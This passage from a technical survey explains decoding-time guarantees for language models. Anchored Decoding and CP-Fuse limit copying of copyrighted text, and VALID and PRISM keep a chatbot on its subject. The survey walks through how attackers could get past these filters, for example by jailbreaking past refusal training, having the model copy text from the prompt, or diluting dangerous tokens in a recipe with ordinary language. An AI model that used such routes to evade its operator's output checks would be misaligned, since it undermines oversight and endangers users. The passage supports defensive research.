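| Mathematics abstracts | 1,398 | 42 | 342 | 56 |
| Short stories | 1,316 | 26 | 37 | 28 |

CP-Fuse did not reduce quality, solving 47% of the problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, compared with 42% and 43% for the two original models. The evidence on looser copying of code is mixed. The Python outputs' score on JPlag, a plagiarism detector, fell from 1.00 to 0.03. On Dolos, another detector, they still scored 0.70, compared with 0.40 for a model that had never seen the solutions.

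CP-Fuse makes the divergence small but doesn't guarantee a bound on it. Its balancing property applies to an average over the next token, and the operator can't set a limit in advance. Like CP-Δ, it also requires a clean split of the copyrighted material, which few operators of existing models can arrange.

### A budget for each token

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, let the operator choose the limit. They pair a reference model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text with a stronger working model trained on unfiltered data. For the main experiments, they trained a reference model, TinyComma 1.8B, on 169.5 billion tokens of the Common Pile, an openly licensed collection, and gave it the same vocabulary as the working model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

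Ideally, the system would be the distribution over whole answers that is closest to the working model among all those within a KL divergence of $K$ from the reference model. Finding it would mean searching over every possible text, so He and colleagues solve a small version of the problem at each token. Let $l$ and $g$ be the next-token distributions of the working and reference models, and let $k_t$ be the budget for step $t$. The decoder finds

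$$\min_p D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,l)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,g)\le k_t.$$

The answer is a weighted geometric mean,

$$p(v)=\frac{l(v)^{w}\,g(v)^{1-w}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one and $w$ is the largest weight between 0 and 1 that fits the budget. With no budget, $w=0$ and the token comes from the reference model. If the working model itself is within budget, $w=1$ and nothing changes. Otherwise a standard root-finding routine locates $w$.

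Suppose the vocabulary has three words and the text so far is "The old clock began to". The working model has memorised a novel in which the next word is "sing". The reference model puts most of its probability on "tick" and "chime". Budgets here are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits).

| Next word | Reference model | Working model | KL budget 0.13 | KL budget 1.27 | Max-divergence budget 1.27 |
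|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sing | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.071 |
| tick | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.4375 | 0.25 | 0.464 |
| chime | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.4375 | 0.25 | 0.464 |

For the budget of 1.27 nats, the weight is one half. The square root of $0.98\times0.02$ is 0.14 for the first token, and the square root of $0.01\times0.49$ is 0.07 for each of the other two tokens. Dividing these values by their sum gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The divergence from the reference model is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.02)+0.5\ln(0.25/0.49)=1.27$ nats, which uses up the budget. Releasing the working model's own distribution would use 3.74 nats.

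If 20 consecutive words of the novel looked like this and each step had a budget of 1.27 nats, the system would reproduce all 20 with probability $0.5^{20}$, about one in a million, compared with 67% for the working model on its own.

The last column shows a variant that limits the max divergence. It caps each word's probability at $e^{k_t}$ times its reference probability, which is $3.57\times0.02=0.071$ for "sing", and scales up the other words so that the probabilities sum to 1. The KL version made "sing" 25 times as likely as the reference model did, because its budget limits only the average log ratio.

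### From single steps to the whole answer

Step budgets add up because of the chain rule for KL divergence. The log ratio for a whole text is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. Averaging over texts drawn from the system $M$ gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,G(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim M}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,g_t)\Big]\le\sum_t k_t\le K.$$

Each term is within its budget whatever the earlier tokens were, so the sum is within the total budget. This gives near access-freeness in its KL form for every prompt. The argument for the max-divergence variant is more direct, because the log ratio of any complete text is the sum of per-step log ratios, each at most $k_t$. In both cases the reference model is also conditioned on the prompt, and He and colleagues do not address users who paste in a copyrighted text and ask for it back.

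A constant allowance of $k$ per token wastes budget wherever the models agree. Anchored Decoding therefore carries unspent budget forward:

$$k_t=\max\Big(0,\ (t+1)k-\text{spent so far}-\delta(x)\Big).$$

Steps count from zero, and $\delta(x)$ is a debt that the system starts with if the prompt looks like memorised text. The decoder computes it by taking the log likelihood ratio of each prompt token under the two models and averaging the five largest positive values. With $k=1.5$ and a debt of 4 nats, the first two tokens come entirely from the reference model and the third has a budget of at most 0.5 nats. He and colleagues added the debt because copying in their tests clustered at the start of the continuation.

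Budget saved on early tokens can also allow copying later. Suppose a prompt asks the system to count to 100, the models agree completely on those 100 tokens, and there is no debt. With $k=1.5$, the system has saved 150 nats. If a memorised passage follows in which every step uses 3.74 nats, as with "sing", the decoder can release the working model's distribution unchanged for 67 tokens. It would print all 67 memorised words about a quarter of the time, without exceeding the total budget.

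### How well it works

He and colleagues tested continuations of passages from 16 copyrighted novels, using six measures of exact and near-exact copying. A language model graded fluency from 1 to 5. For factual accuracy, the systems wrote biographies of 183 people, and a program checked each claim against web search results. Answers had at most 200 tokens. These are results for TinyComma 1.8B and Llama 3.1 70B:

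| System | Longest copied run, in words | Fluency | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.67 | 3.02 | 9% |
| Working model | 10.73 | 4.04 | 52% |
| CP-Fuse | 2.26 | 3.21 | 20% |
| Anchored Decoding, $k=0.5$ | 1.67 | 3.52 | 24% |
| $k=1.5$ | 1.73 | 3.86 | 48% |
| $k=3$ | 2.22 | 4.01 | 53% |
| $k=5$ | 3.49 | 4.02 | 53% |
| $k=10$ | 5.79 | 4.02 | 54% |
| $k=20$ | 10.63 | 4.05 | 54% |

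At $k=1.5$, copying is almost as rare as under the reference model, and the output keeps most of the working model's factual accuracy. The comparison puts CP-Fuse at a disadvantage because it is designed for two equally capable models with separate training data. TokenSwap, a simpler method that takes only the probabilities of common words such as "the" from the smaller model, did better than CP-Fuse. Among settings that removed at least 75% of the excess copying, TokenSwap's best scores were 44% for claims and 3.77 for fluency, against 53% and 4.02 for Anchored Decoding.

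The method also kept most of the working model's skill on other tasks. At $k=1.5$ it solved 48.8% of a sample from HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 50.6% for the working model and 1.8% for the reference model.

The overhead is small because the reference model is small. Generation took about 1.1 times as long as with the working model alone, and the first token took 196 milliseconds instead of 181.

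Many pairs of models split text into tokens differently, so their next-token distributions can't be compared directly. For these pairs, He and colleagues convert both models' predictions into probabilities for the next byte and apply the same algorithm to bytes. They tested five such pairs and again found a better trade-off between copying and quality than with the other methods. An English token is about four bytes long, so the same $k$ allows roughly four times the total budget. The byte version was 1.5 times slower than the working model, and computing the debt increased the time to the first byte from 0.19 to 3.6 seconds.

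Replacing the KL limit with the max-divergence limit gave He and colleagues a better trade-off for fluency but a worse one for factual accuracy. A plausible reason is that an uncommon fact often depends on one or two words that are very unlikely under the reference model, and the max-divergence limit caps the probability of those words. Removing the debt, using a fixed allowance at every step, and making the whole budget available at the start each gave a worse trade-off.

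### What the budget says about one passage

With $k=1.5$ and 200 tokens, the guarantee caps the KL divergence at 300 nats. Suppose the reference model gives some passage a probability of $e^{-S}$. A system that always printed the passage would have a KL divergence of exactly $S$, so a budget of $S$ or more allows the system to copy it every time. A system that printed it half the time and otherwise followed the reference model would have a divergence of about $S/2$. If $S$ is 600, the 300-nat budget therefore allows the passage to appear in half of the answers, although the reference model would essentially never write it. A max-divergence budget of 300 nats would rule that out, but a max-divergence budget of $S$ or more would also allow the system to print the passage every time.

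In *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, Vijayavallabh (2026) compared such budgets with 758 passages from copyrighted books, each 64 tokens long. Their median $S$ was 205 nats. At $k=3$, the budget of 600 nats exceeded $S$ for every passage, so the guarantee did not rule out copying any of them. The 300-nat budget at $k=1.5$, the setting He and colleagues used for their programming test, also exceeds the median. For a 50-token stretch, the median $S$ is 160 nats. At that value, the guarantee sets no limit on the probability of copying when $k$ is about 0.8 or higher, and at $k=0.5$ it limits that probability to 63%.

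The low copying rates at $k=1.5$ are still real, and Vijayavallabh's measurements help explain them. Following the working model used about 0.86 nats per token on ordinary prompts, while a typical protected passage needs about 3.2. A budget of 1.5 is therefore enough for most ordinary text but too small for memorised text. In tests with nine pairs of models, near-verbatim copying began when $k$ reached 0.88 to 1.17 times the nats per token that the passage needed. This is good evidence that the decoder works on prompts like those tested, but it is weaker than a bound for every prompt, as the counting example shows.

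A fixed total budget would keep the guarantee meaningful for long answers, but it would leave little for each token. Vijayavallabh proves that under a total KL budget of $K$, the expected number of tokens at which the system departs from the reference model by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $K/\varepsilon$. With $K=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the bound is 20 tokens, however long the answer is.

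Vijayavallabh also built a variant that limits the max divergence over every stretch of 50 tokens, so the budget no longer grows with the length of the answer. At 80 nats per stretch, the chance of copying the median stretch exactly is below $e^{-79}$, given the text before it. Copying a shorter span uses less of the budget, however, and at that setting about 1% of the words in the protected passages were reproduced in near-verbatim spans of 20 words or more.

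### Token control and whole-answer rejection

Anchored Decoding never abstains. When the budget runs out, it continues with text from the reference model, and the user gets no sign of the switch. He and colleagues print several of its biographies of IU, a South Korean singer. At $k=0.1$ the system described an American man, and at $k=0.5$ a woman born in Los Angeles. It got the nationality right only at $k=1$. Returning no answer would have been less misleading.

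With these models and a small cap, though, that whole-answer filter would have to abstain very often. At 0.86 nats per token, an ordinary 200-token answer from the working model has an average log ratio of about 171 nats, so the filter would need a cap near $e^{171}$ to release even half of such answers. A cap that high gives no meaningful guarantee for the median 50-token stretch of a protected book, and neither do the token budgets.

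Token-level control suits streaming, where users see words as the system produces them, because it sets the probabilities for each token before drawing it. A whole-answer filter can't compute the final ratio until the answer ends, and it must start again after a rejection. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that rejection sampling has no guaranteed limit on the number of draws. But a streaming system can't withdraw words the user has already read.

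The two approaches also distort the text differently. A hard whole-answer test removes some answers and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) calls this kind of sampling unbiased, unlike methods that remove forbidden tokens one step at a time. *AdapTrack* (2025) attributes the bias to rescaling the remaining tokens' probabilities at each step, which divides by different numbers for different texts.

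Suppose half of a model's answers start with A and half with B, and a rule permits everything after B but only 1% of what follows A. If whole answers are rejected, about 1% of the released answers start with A. If forbidden tokens are removed one at a time, 50% still do, because the method chooses between A and B before the rule has any effect and then forces every answer that starts with A into the permitted 1%. Both papers deal with strict rules, such as producing valid JSON, a data format. Anchored Decoding also rescales at each step, and He and colleagues acknowledge that its step-by-step solution may differ from the best distribution over whole answers. The method can use up its budget on an opening that only the working model can finish well, and then have to complete the sentence with the reference model.

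## Keeping a chatbot on its subject: VALID

CP-Fuse and Anchored Decoding steer a text while the system writes it. Emde and colleagues returned to accepting or rejecting whole answers, using the test to keep a chatbot on its subject. A health service might build a chatbot for simple medical questions on a general model, which can also write love poems or plan a tax fraud. Developers train such models to decline unsuitable requests, but attackers keep finding prompts that get around this training. Some attackers want free use of an expensive model, and others want to embarrass its operator. One supermarket's meal planner made the news for suggesting toxic recipes to people who entered toxic ingredients.

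Their method is VALID (Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal), and its guarantee covers one exact text at a time.

### The target domain and the forbidden set

The operator first chooses a target domain, which is all the texts the service should produce, such as answers to health questions. Everything else is out of domain, but only some of it needs to go in the forbidden set. To decide what does, Emde and colleagues suggest asking whether an attacker would want a text and whether it could harm users, the operator or anyone else. A guide to tax fraud belongs in the set for both reasons. A love poem harms no reader, but an operator may still forbid poems because writing them for strangers uses up computing capacity. The sentence "The sky is blue", repeated three times, can stay out of the set because it is harmless and nobody would attack a system to get it.

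Two definitions describe the guarantee. A system $M$ has an atomic certificate $\epsilon_y$ for a text $y$ if

$$M(y\mid x)\le\epsilon_y\quad\text{for every prompt }x.$$

This is a per-string bound. The system has a domain certificate $\epsilon$ for the forbidden set $F$ if

$$M(y\mid x)\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every prompt }x\text{ and every }y\in F.$$

The domain certificate is therefore only as strong as the weakest atomic certificate in the set. Atomic certificates should be small for forbidden texts and large for wanted ones, because a low ceiling on the probability of a correct medical answer could keep the chatbot from giving it.

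The ideal reference model would be an oracle that gives wanted texts a high probability and forbidden texts a probability of zero. A system within any finite max divergence of this oracle could never produce a forbidden text, since every multiple of zero is zero. No such oracle exists, so Emde and colleagues use a small language model trained from scratch only on text from the target domain, which they call the guide model. If that domain is medicine, the guide model should give tax advice a very low probability, though not zero, because its training data contains none.

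### How VALID decides

VALID adapts CP-k, the copyright filter. It replaces the two shard models with one reference model that does not see the prompt, and it abstains after $T$ failed attempts. It also counts the tokens in each answer, $N$, and releases the answer if

$$\log\frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)}\le kN.$$

The cap is therefore $2^{kN}$ and grows with the length of the answer. Any given text has a fixed length, so the proof for a fixed cap carries over and gives

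$$M(y\mid x)\le 2^{kN}\cdot T\cdot G(y).$$

This formula holds only if the test uses base-2 logarithms. Emde and colleagues write "log" without a base, and most programming libraries return natural logarithms, which change the factor in the bound to $e^{kN}$. For $k=5$ and 50 tokens, that is about $10^{109}$ instead of $10^{75}$, so an operator who ran the test with natural logarithms but used the base-2 formula for the bound would overstate the guarantee by 33 orders of magnitude.

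### Why the cap grows with length

The log ratio of a text is a sum over its tokens, so longer texts tend to have larger ratios whatever their subject. In an example from Emde and colleagues, the working model assigns each token of an on-topic answer a probability of 0.1 and the reference model assigns it 0.05, so each token adds 1 bit to the log ratio. For an off-topic answer, the reference model assigns each token a probability of only 0.01, so each token adds 3.3 bits.

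With a fixed limit of 10 bits, the filter would reject every on-topic answer longer than 10 tokens but release off-topic answers of up to three tokens. A limit of 2 bits per token separates on-topic from off-topic answers at any length.

The effect on the guarantee depends on how familiar the text is to the reference model. If $\bar g$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the reference model gives to the tokens of $y$, the bound becomes

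$$M(y\mid x)\le T\,(2^k\bar g)^N.$$

With $k=2$, the off-topic answer has $2^k\bar g=0.04$, so the bound on its probability falls by a factor of 25 with every token. But $k=2$ is a low setting. On medical texts, Emde and colleagues got the best separation at $k=5.35$, where $2^k$ is about 41. At that setting, the bound shrinks with length only if $\bar g$ is below about 2.5%. If a text has a higher $\bar g$, the bound exceeds 1 and doesn't limit the text's probability.

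### What an attacker has to do

Suppose the off-topic answer from the example has 10 tokens and $k$ is 2. The reference model gives the whole answer a probability of $10^{-20}$. The cap is $2^{20}$, or about a million, so the ceiling for a single attempt is about $10^{-14}$.

Even on an ordinary prompt, the working model writes the text with probability $10^{-10}$, at 0.1 per token, which is too high to pass the filter. The attacker must therefore find a prompt that lowers this probability to $10^{-14}$ or below. With the best such prompt, the attacker would need about 100 trillion requests, on average, to get the text once.

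Emde and colleagues also point out practical obstacles for attackers. Many automated attacks search for the prompt that makes a chosen text as likely as possible, which now pushes the text over the limit. The search is also harder because the limit applies to the whole text and does not split into separate conditions on each token. The attacker may have a copy of the working model, but probably not of the custom reference model. The theorem does not depend on these obstacles and holds even against an attacker who has both models.

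### Three tests on existing texts

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three subjects. The working models were Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, and Meta's Llama 3. All the reference models used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

| Target domain | Working model | Size of reference model | Off-topic test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned on the plays | 33.7 million parameters | Film reviews, short texts from a reasoning test, an old Bible |
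| Newsgroup posts about computing | Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned on the posts | 109.3 million | Posts on other subjects, plus all the texts in the row above |
| Medical questions and answers | Llama 3 8B | 184 million | Answers to general questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset |

The Shakespeare model has only about one million parameters beyond those that represent its vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Emde and colleagues trained the medical model on about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA, a collection based on biomedical research. They then trained it further on Llama's answers to PubMedQA questions to adapt it to Llama's way of writing.

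In the main tests, Emde and colleagues calculated how the filter would treat existing texts from the datasets, without having a model generate answers. They set $k$ so that the filter rejected 10% of the on-topic texts. In all three tests, at least 95% of the off-topic texts then had a ceiling below $10^{-10}$ for a single attempt.

A ceiling below $10^{-10}$ is weaker evidence for long texts than for short ones. The Shakespeare and newsgroup tests scored passages of 128 tokens, and at that length the ceiling is below $10^{-10}$ whenever $2^k\bar g$ is below 0.84. Almost any exact passage of that length is improbable, even if it is on topic. The gap between on-topic and off-topic passages is better evidence, and the off-topic ceilings were clearly lower in all three tests.

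The gap was smallest for medicine, partly because the SQuAD answers were shorter than the medical ones, and short texts have higher probabilities. When Emde and colleagues resampled both sets to the same distribution of lengths, between 15 and 38 tokens, the gap widened.

### The constriction ratio

To measure how much the filter adds, Emde and colleagues compare the ceiling for a text under the working model alone with its ceiling under VALID. They call the result the constriction ratio:

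$$\mathrm{CR}_k=\frac{\epsilon_y(L)}{\epsilon_y(M)}.$$

Nobody knows a useful upper bound on the probability that an unfiltered model will produce a given text, because some prompt might make that text nearly certain. The comparison therefore uses $L(y\mid x)$, the probability of the text given the ordinary prompt paired with it in the dataset. An attacker could find a prompt that makes the text much more likely, so this substitution understates the improvement.

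At a false refusal rate of 10%, the median constriction ratio for off-topic texts in the medical test was about $10^{24}$, and 99% of the ratios were above $10^{6.3}$. The medians for the other two subjects were higher.

With one attempt and this substitution, the ratio is $L(y\mid x)/(2^{kN}G(y))$, the factor by which the text's probability exceeds the cap. The filter rejects the text exactly when this ratio is above 1, so a median of $10^{24}$ means the typical off-topic text failed the test by a wide margin. The ratio gives no separate evidence about attacks, because it is computed from the same two probabilities as the test.

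The filter best separated medical from off-topic texts at $k=5.35$, where it rejected 99% of off-topic texts and only 1% of medical ones, with a median constriction ratio of $10^{19}$. A lower $k$ tightens every ceiling but rejects more good answers.

### Answers that the model writes itself

A deployed filter judges answers that its own working model has just written. Emde and colleagues therefore gave Llama the medical and the off-topic questions and applied VALID to its replies. They describe the results as in line with the earlier ones and report a median constriction ratio of $10^{40}$ at the best setting. A table in their appendix, which compares reference models of different sizes on such replies, gives a less favourable picture. These are its figures for the 184-million-parameter model:

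| False refusal rate | Constriction ratio, 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10^{-198}$ | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{43}$ |
| 5% | $10^{-42}$ | $10^{18}$ | $10^{162}$ |
| 10% | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{33}$ | $10^{229}$ |
| 20% | $10^{3}$ | $10^{50}$ | $10^{302}$ |

An answer passes if its ratio is below 1, so when the filter refused 1% of the medical answers, it released more than half of Llama's off-topic ones. To stop more than 90% of the off-topic answers, it had to refuse somewhere between 10% and 20% of the medical ones. The filter separated dataset texts almost perfectly, but it did not separate generated answers as well. The experiments used ordinary questions from datasets and no jailbreak prompts.

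The smallest reference model (27 million parameters) did worse, with a median of $10^{24}$ at 10% false refusals. A 60-million-parameter model reached $10^{35}$, slightly better than the largest model. Emde and colleagues suspect the largest model had begun to overfit its limited training data.

Allowing five attempts instead of one roughly halved the false refusal rate for $k$ above 2. It also raised the bound by a factor of five, which is little on this scale. Emde and colleagues note that retries don't help if the working model samples at a temperature near zero, because it then produces the same answer each time. Retries also give off-topic answers more chances to pass. If one off-topic answer in ten passes on a single attempt, five attempts could let an answer through for up to 41% of off-topic questions.

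An operator who wants a narrow chatbot could instead deploy a small model trained only on the target domain. Emde and colleagues tried this on an artificial task, sorting short lists of numbers. The small model produced a correct sequence 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the general model. The reference model in VALID only scores answers, which is easier than writing them.

### PubMedQA at a chosen certificate

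An operator would normally decide on an acceptable risk before choosing $k$. Emde and colleagues work backwards from the domain certificate, solving

$$\max_{y\in D_F}\{kN+\log T+\log G(y)\}=\log\epsilon,$$

where $D_F$ is a finite set of off-topic test texts that stands in for the forbidden set. With one attempt, a certificate of $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ on the medical task cost 15% false refusals.

PubMedQA@ε, a score devised for VALID, measures how the filter affects useful work. Each item in the PubMedQA benchmark has a research question, a correct label (yes, no or maybe) and a longer written answer. For example, one question is whether Fournier's gangrene, a severe infection, is still dangerous, and the written answer describes the condition as a surgical emergency. Llama earns the point for an item only if it picks the right label and if the filter, set to the chosen $\epsilon$, accepts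 the written answer.

| Certificate | Score |
|---|---|
| No filter | 73.4% |
| $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ | 66.7% |
| $\epsilon=10^{-10}$ | 47.7% |

With the filter, Llama got about 9% fewer items correct at $10^{-5}$ and 35% fewer at $10^{-10}$. The dataset supplies the written answers, so the score does not measure how often a user would receive a correct answer in Llama's own words.

The results were much weaker on medical and related science questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with a score of 37.1% at $\epsilon=1$ and 14.1% at $\epsilon=10^{-10}$. Every system satisfies a certificate of 1, so it guarantees nothing, yet the corresponding filter already rejected many correct answers. Emde and colleagues explain that many MMLU answers were unlike the PubMedQA text used to train the reference model, and their ratios overlapped with those of off-topic texts. The model had learned how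 medical knowledge is written in one dataset, which is narrower than the subject of medicine. The researchers expect training the model on similar exam questions to help.

### One bad answer a year

Emde and colleagues illustrate the domain certificate with a system that handles 10 requests per second. If its operator can tolerate one answer from the off-topic test set per year, they recommend $\epsilon\approx10^{-9}$. The system handles about 315 million requests a year, so one such answer a year corresponds to a probability of $3.2\times10^{-9}$ per request.

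However, that is the probability of getting any text in the set, while $\epsilon$ limits the probability of each text separately. At $\epsilon=10^{-9}$, one exact text can appear at most 0.3 times a year on average. If the test set contains 1,000 texts, the same certificate allows up to 315 appearances a year on average. Keeping the total to one a year would require $\epsilon=3.2\times10^{-12}$.

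The operator could get a better figure by adding up the individual ceilings, since most are far below the largest. The result would still cover only those 1,000 exact texts, and an attacker who wants help with tax fraud will accept any wording.

To cover every wording, the operator would need an event bound. With a length-scaled cap, the calculation has to treat each length separately. Let $F_{50}$ be the set of all forbidden texts that are exactly 50 tokens long. Every text in it has the same cap, so

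$$M(F_{50}\mid x)\le T\cdot2^{50k}\cdot G(F_{50}).$$

At $k=5.35$, the factor $2^{50k}$ is about $2^{267}$, or roughly $10^{80}$. The bound is useful only if the reference model's chance of writing any forbidden text of that length is smaller than about $10^{-80}$. No operator could confirm this by sampling. A reference model that wrote such a text once in a billion answers would miss the requirement by about 70 orders of magnitude. The factor is larger for longer texts.

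A fixed cap of $2^{267}$ would be just as weak for 50-token answers, and a small fixed cap would reject most good ones. The cap has to be large because the reference model assigns good answers much lower probabilities than the working model does. Part of this difference arises because the reference model isn't given the prompt. Suppose users ask a million different medical questions equally often, and each has its own correct answer. A working model that is given the question can assign the right answer a probability near 1, but a model without the question can assign each answer only about one in a million. The log ratio is then about 20 bits even if the reference model is perfect. That is far less than 267 bits, so much of the allowance probably makes up for how poorly the reference model predicts language.

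Emde and colleagues chose per-string bounds because they considered the sum over the forbidden set intractable. They argue that a finite sample gives a more precise estimate of the worst case over single texts. But the largest value in a sample may be lower than the largest value in the whole set, and is never higher. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen texts has a ceiling above $\epsilon$, an operator can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of texts from the same source do. An attacker can choose texts from that small fraction, or ask for texts unlike any in the source.

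The maximum also depends on which extreme cases remain in the test set. For the newsgroup test, Emde and colleagues report the 99.99th percentile as the maximum, because some texts consisted of repeated place names and had very high probabilities under both models. For the medical test, they removed SQuAD answers that could also be medical, such as "10 million people every year", and focused on answers of at least 10 tokens. These are reasonable ways to clean data, but short and predictable texts are the ones that would raise the maximum. On their project page, Emde and colleagues accurately describe the $10^{-10}$ certificate as holding "on a finite set of out-of-domain responses".

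The per-string bound is useful when the harm lies in one exact text, such as a confidential notice that the system must not print. Even then, adding a polite opening sentence to the notice makes it a different text with its own bound. For off-topic answers in general, the measured rejection rates are more relevant evidence, but they apply only to the questions tested and don't guarantee similar results for other prompts.

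### What the reference model cannot recognise

Hiding the prompt from the reference model keeps an attacker from influencing $G(y)$ directly, but it also removes context. Emde and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for tax advice. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about how often a tax report is due and a bad one to a question about how often to shower, but the reference model gives the words the same probability in both cases, so the filter may release the bad answer too. They suggest training the working model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer. That would help with ordinary users, but attackers already know how to get around this kind of training.

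An attacker can also influence the reference probability indirectly, by getting the working model to copy text from the prompt into its answer. If the copied text is likely under the reference model, the whole answer may pass more easily. Emde and colleagues reply that the attacker sees only whether an answer passed, not the reference model's scores, and that a model trained without dangerous instructions is very unlikely to produce them. The theorem still limits the probability of each complete answer, including any copied text. But because the working model writes the answer, the attack depends on whether the ratio for the whole text stays within the cap, which the experiments did not test.

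The most serious acknowledged limitation of VALID is that its reference model captures little of the meaning of the text it scores, and often can't distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning. VALID can therefore keep a chatbot from discussing other subjects, but probably can't ensure good advice on its own. For example, it could let a medical chatbot recommend a dangerous dose, because the recommendation would still be in medical language.

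The toxic recipes from the meal planner would be a hard case for the same reason. Suppose 95 of a recipe's 100 tokens are ordinary cooking language and add 2 bits each to the log ratio. The other five belong to the names of the chemicals that make it dangerous, and add 20 bits each. The ordinary tokens bring the average down to 2.9 bits per token, well below a threshold of 5.35, so the recipe passes.

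*Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this weakness to training the reference model from scratch on limited text.

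## A stronger guide model: PRISM

VALID's reference model has to learn both language and medicine from one dataset, and most organisations have only a limited amount of text on their own subject. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed PRISM (PRetrained In-domain Score for Model certification), which keeps VALID's accept-or-reject rule but starts from a guide model that had already learned general language. This is Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that Meta trained on a broad range of text.

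A broadly trained guide has the opposite weakness, since its training text covers tax fraud as well as medicine. When Zhang and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B without further training, a randomly chosen off-topic answer had a higher likelihood ratio than a randomly chosen medical one only 29% of the time, which is worse than guessing. PRISM therefore trains the guide on both kinds of answer, raising its scores for medical ones and lowering them for off-topic ones. Off-topic text is easy to obtain, because an operator can remove the medical conversations from a general chat dataset.

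The evidence that a shortage of data limits VALID is mixed. Zhang and colleagues retrained its guide on between 5,000 and 20,000 medical examples and compared the new versions with the original, which was trained on 200,000. On answers from datasets, the guide trained on 5,000 examples separated the two kinds of text slightly better than the original. If VALID's guide lacks understanding, training it on more text of the same kind may not help.

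### Four ways to train the guide

The simplest variant uses gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts a model to make its training texts more likely, and gradient ascent does the reverse for texts that the model should avoid. With $G_0$ for the guide before this training and $G$ for the guide during it, PRISM-GA minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{medical}}[\log G(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{off-topic}}[\log G(y)].$$

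The second term has no lower limit, so training can always reduce the loss further by making an off-topic answer even less likely.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, developed it for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. It multiplies the gradient-ascent push on each unwanted text by

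$$\frac{2\,G(y)^\beta}{G(y)^\beta+G_0(y)^\beta}.$$

This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely than it was under $G_0$. PRISM-NPO uses $\beta=0.1$, so once an off-topic answer's log probability has fallen by 50 nats, its gradient is only 1.3% as large as under gradient ascent. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this reduction disappears.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to train chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers. PRISM-DPO pairs a random medical answer with a random off-topic one and widens the gap between their log probabilities, each measured relative to $G_0$. Because the loss depends only on the gap, both probabilities can fall, as long as the off-topic one falls further. The loss also levels off once the gap is wide.

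The fourth variant, PRISM-BC, uses the guide as a binary classifier rather than a language model. Zhang and colleagues attach a new output layer that produces one number for the whole answer, and train the model to give medical answers high numbers and off-topic answers low ones.

### Results on off-topic answers

The working model was Llama 3 8B, as in VALID's medical tests. Each PRISM guide was trained on 20,000 medical answers from PubMedQA and about 20,000 off-topic texts from SQuAD, ShareGPT (user conversations with ChatGPT) and Magpie (instructions and answers written by a larger Llama model). VALID's guide was trained without off-topic text.

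The first two columns of results below cover Llama 3 8B's answers to questions from these same sources. The other columns give the probability that an unwanted answer has a higher ratio than an acceptable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat are collections of real chatbot conversations, and none of the guides was trained on them.

| Guide model | Medical answers refused | Off-topic answers caught | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat | False medical answers |
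|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, no further training | 7.4% | 8.7% | 0.187 | 0.148 | 0.841 |
| VALID, 20,000 examples | 8.7% | 91.4% | 0.973 | 0.990 | 0.737 |
| VALID, 200,000 examples | 9.4% | 90.5% | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.801 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.1% | 97.6% | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 3.3% | 92.3% | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.852 |
| DPO | 5.8% | 95.0% | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.860 |
| Classifier | 8.6% | 98.5% | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.924 |

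All four variants improve on VALID, and the improvement holds on the unseen conversations. Gradient ascent has the best balance on Llama's own answers. The classifier catches slightly more off-topic answers but refuses nearly three times as many medical ones, although it refused only 0.1% of the medical answers taken directly from the datasets.

The difference was larger on mathematics disguised as medicine. Zhang and colleagues had Llama write 100 arithmetic problems as clinical stories, such as dosage calculations. VALID's original guide released 14 of them while refusing 17% of the medical answers. The classifier made no errors, but its cutoff was 12.8 on this test and −1.1 on a test with ordinary mathematics questions. Gradient ascent's cutoffs on the two tests were 98.5 and 149.2. Zhang and colleagues apparently chose a cutoff for each test set, whereas a deployed filter would need a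 single cutoff.

### False but plausible medical answers

The last column of the table covers VALID's most serious limitation, which is that its guide often can't tell a medical statement from its opposite. Zhang and colleagues reversed the correct answers to PubMedQA questions and had Llama 3 8B write convincing explanations for the false answers. VALID did worse than the untrained Llama guide, which supports the claim that broad pretraining helps with content. The classifier did best, at 0.924.

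Style may explain part of that result. PubMedQA's answers come from the abstracts of research papers, while Llama wrote the false ones. In the classifier's training data, the medical examples likewise came from researchers and most of the off-topic examples came from chatbots, so the classifier could have learned to treat chatbot prose as a sign of an unwanted answer. Its false refusals rose from 0.1% to 8.6% when Llama wrote the medical answers, which fits this explanation. A fairer test would have had Llama write both the true and the false explanations.

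### Certified scores, and why VALID's fell

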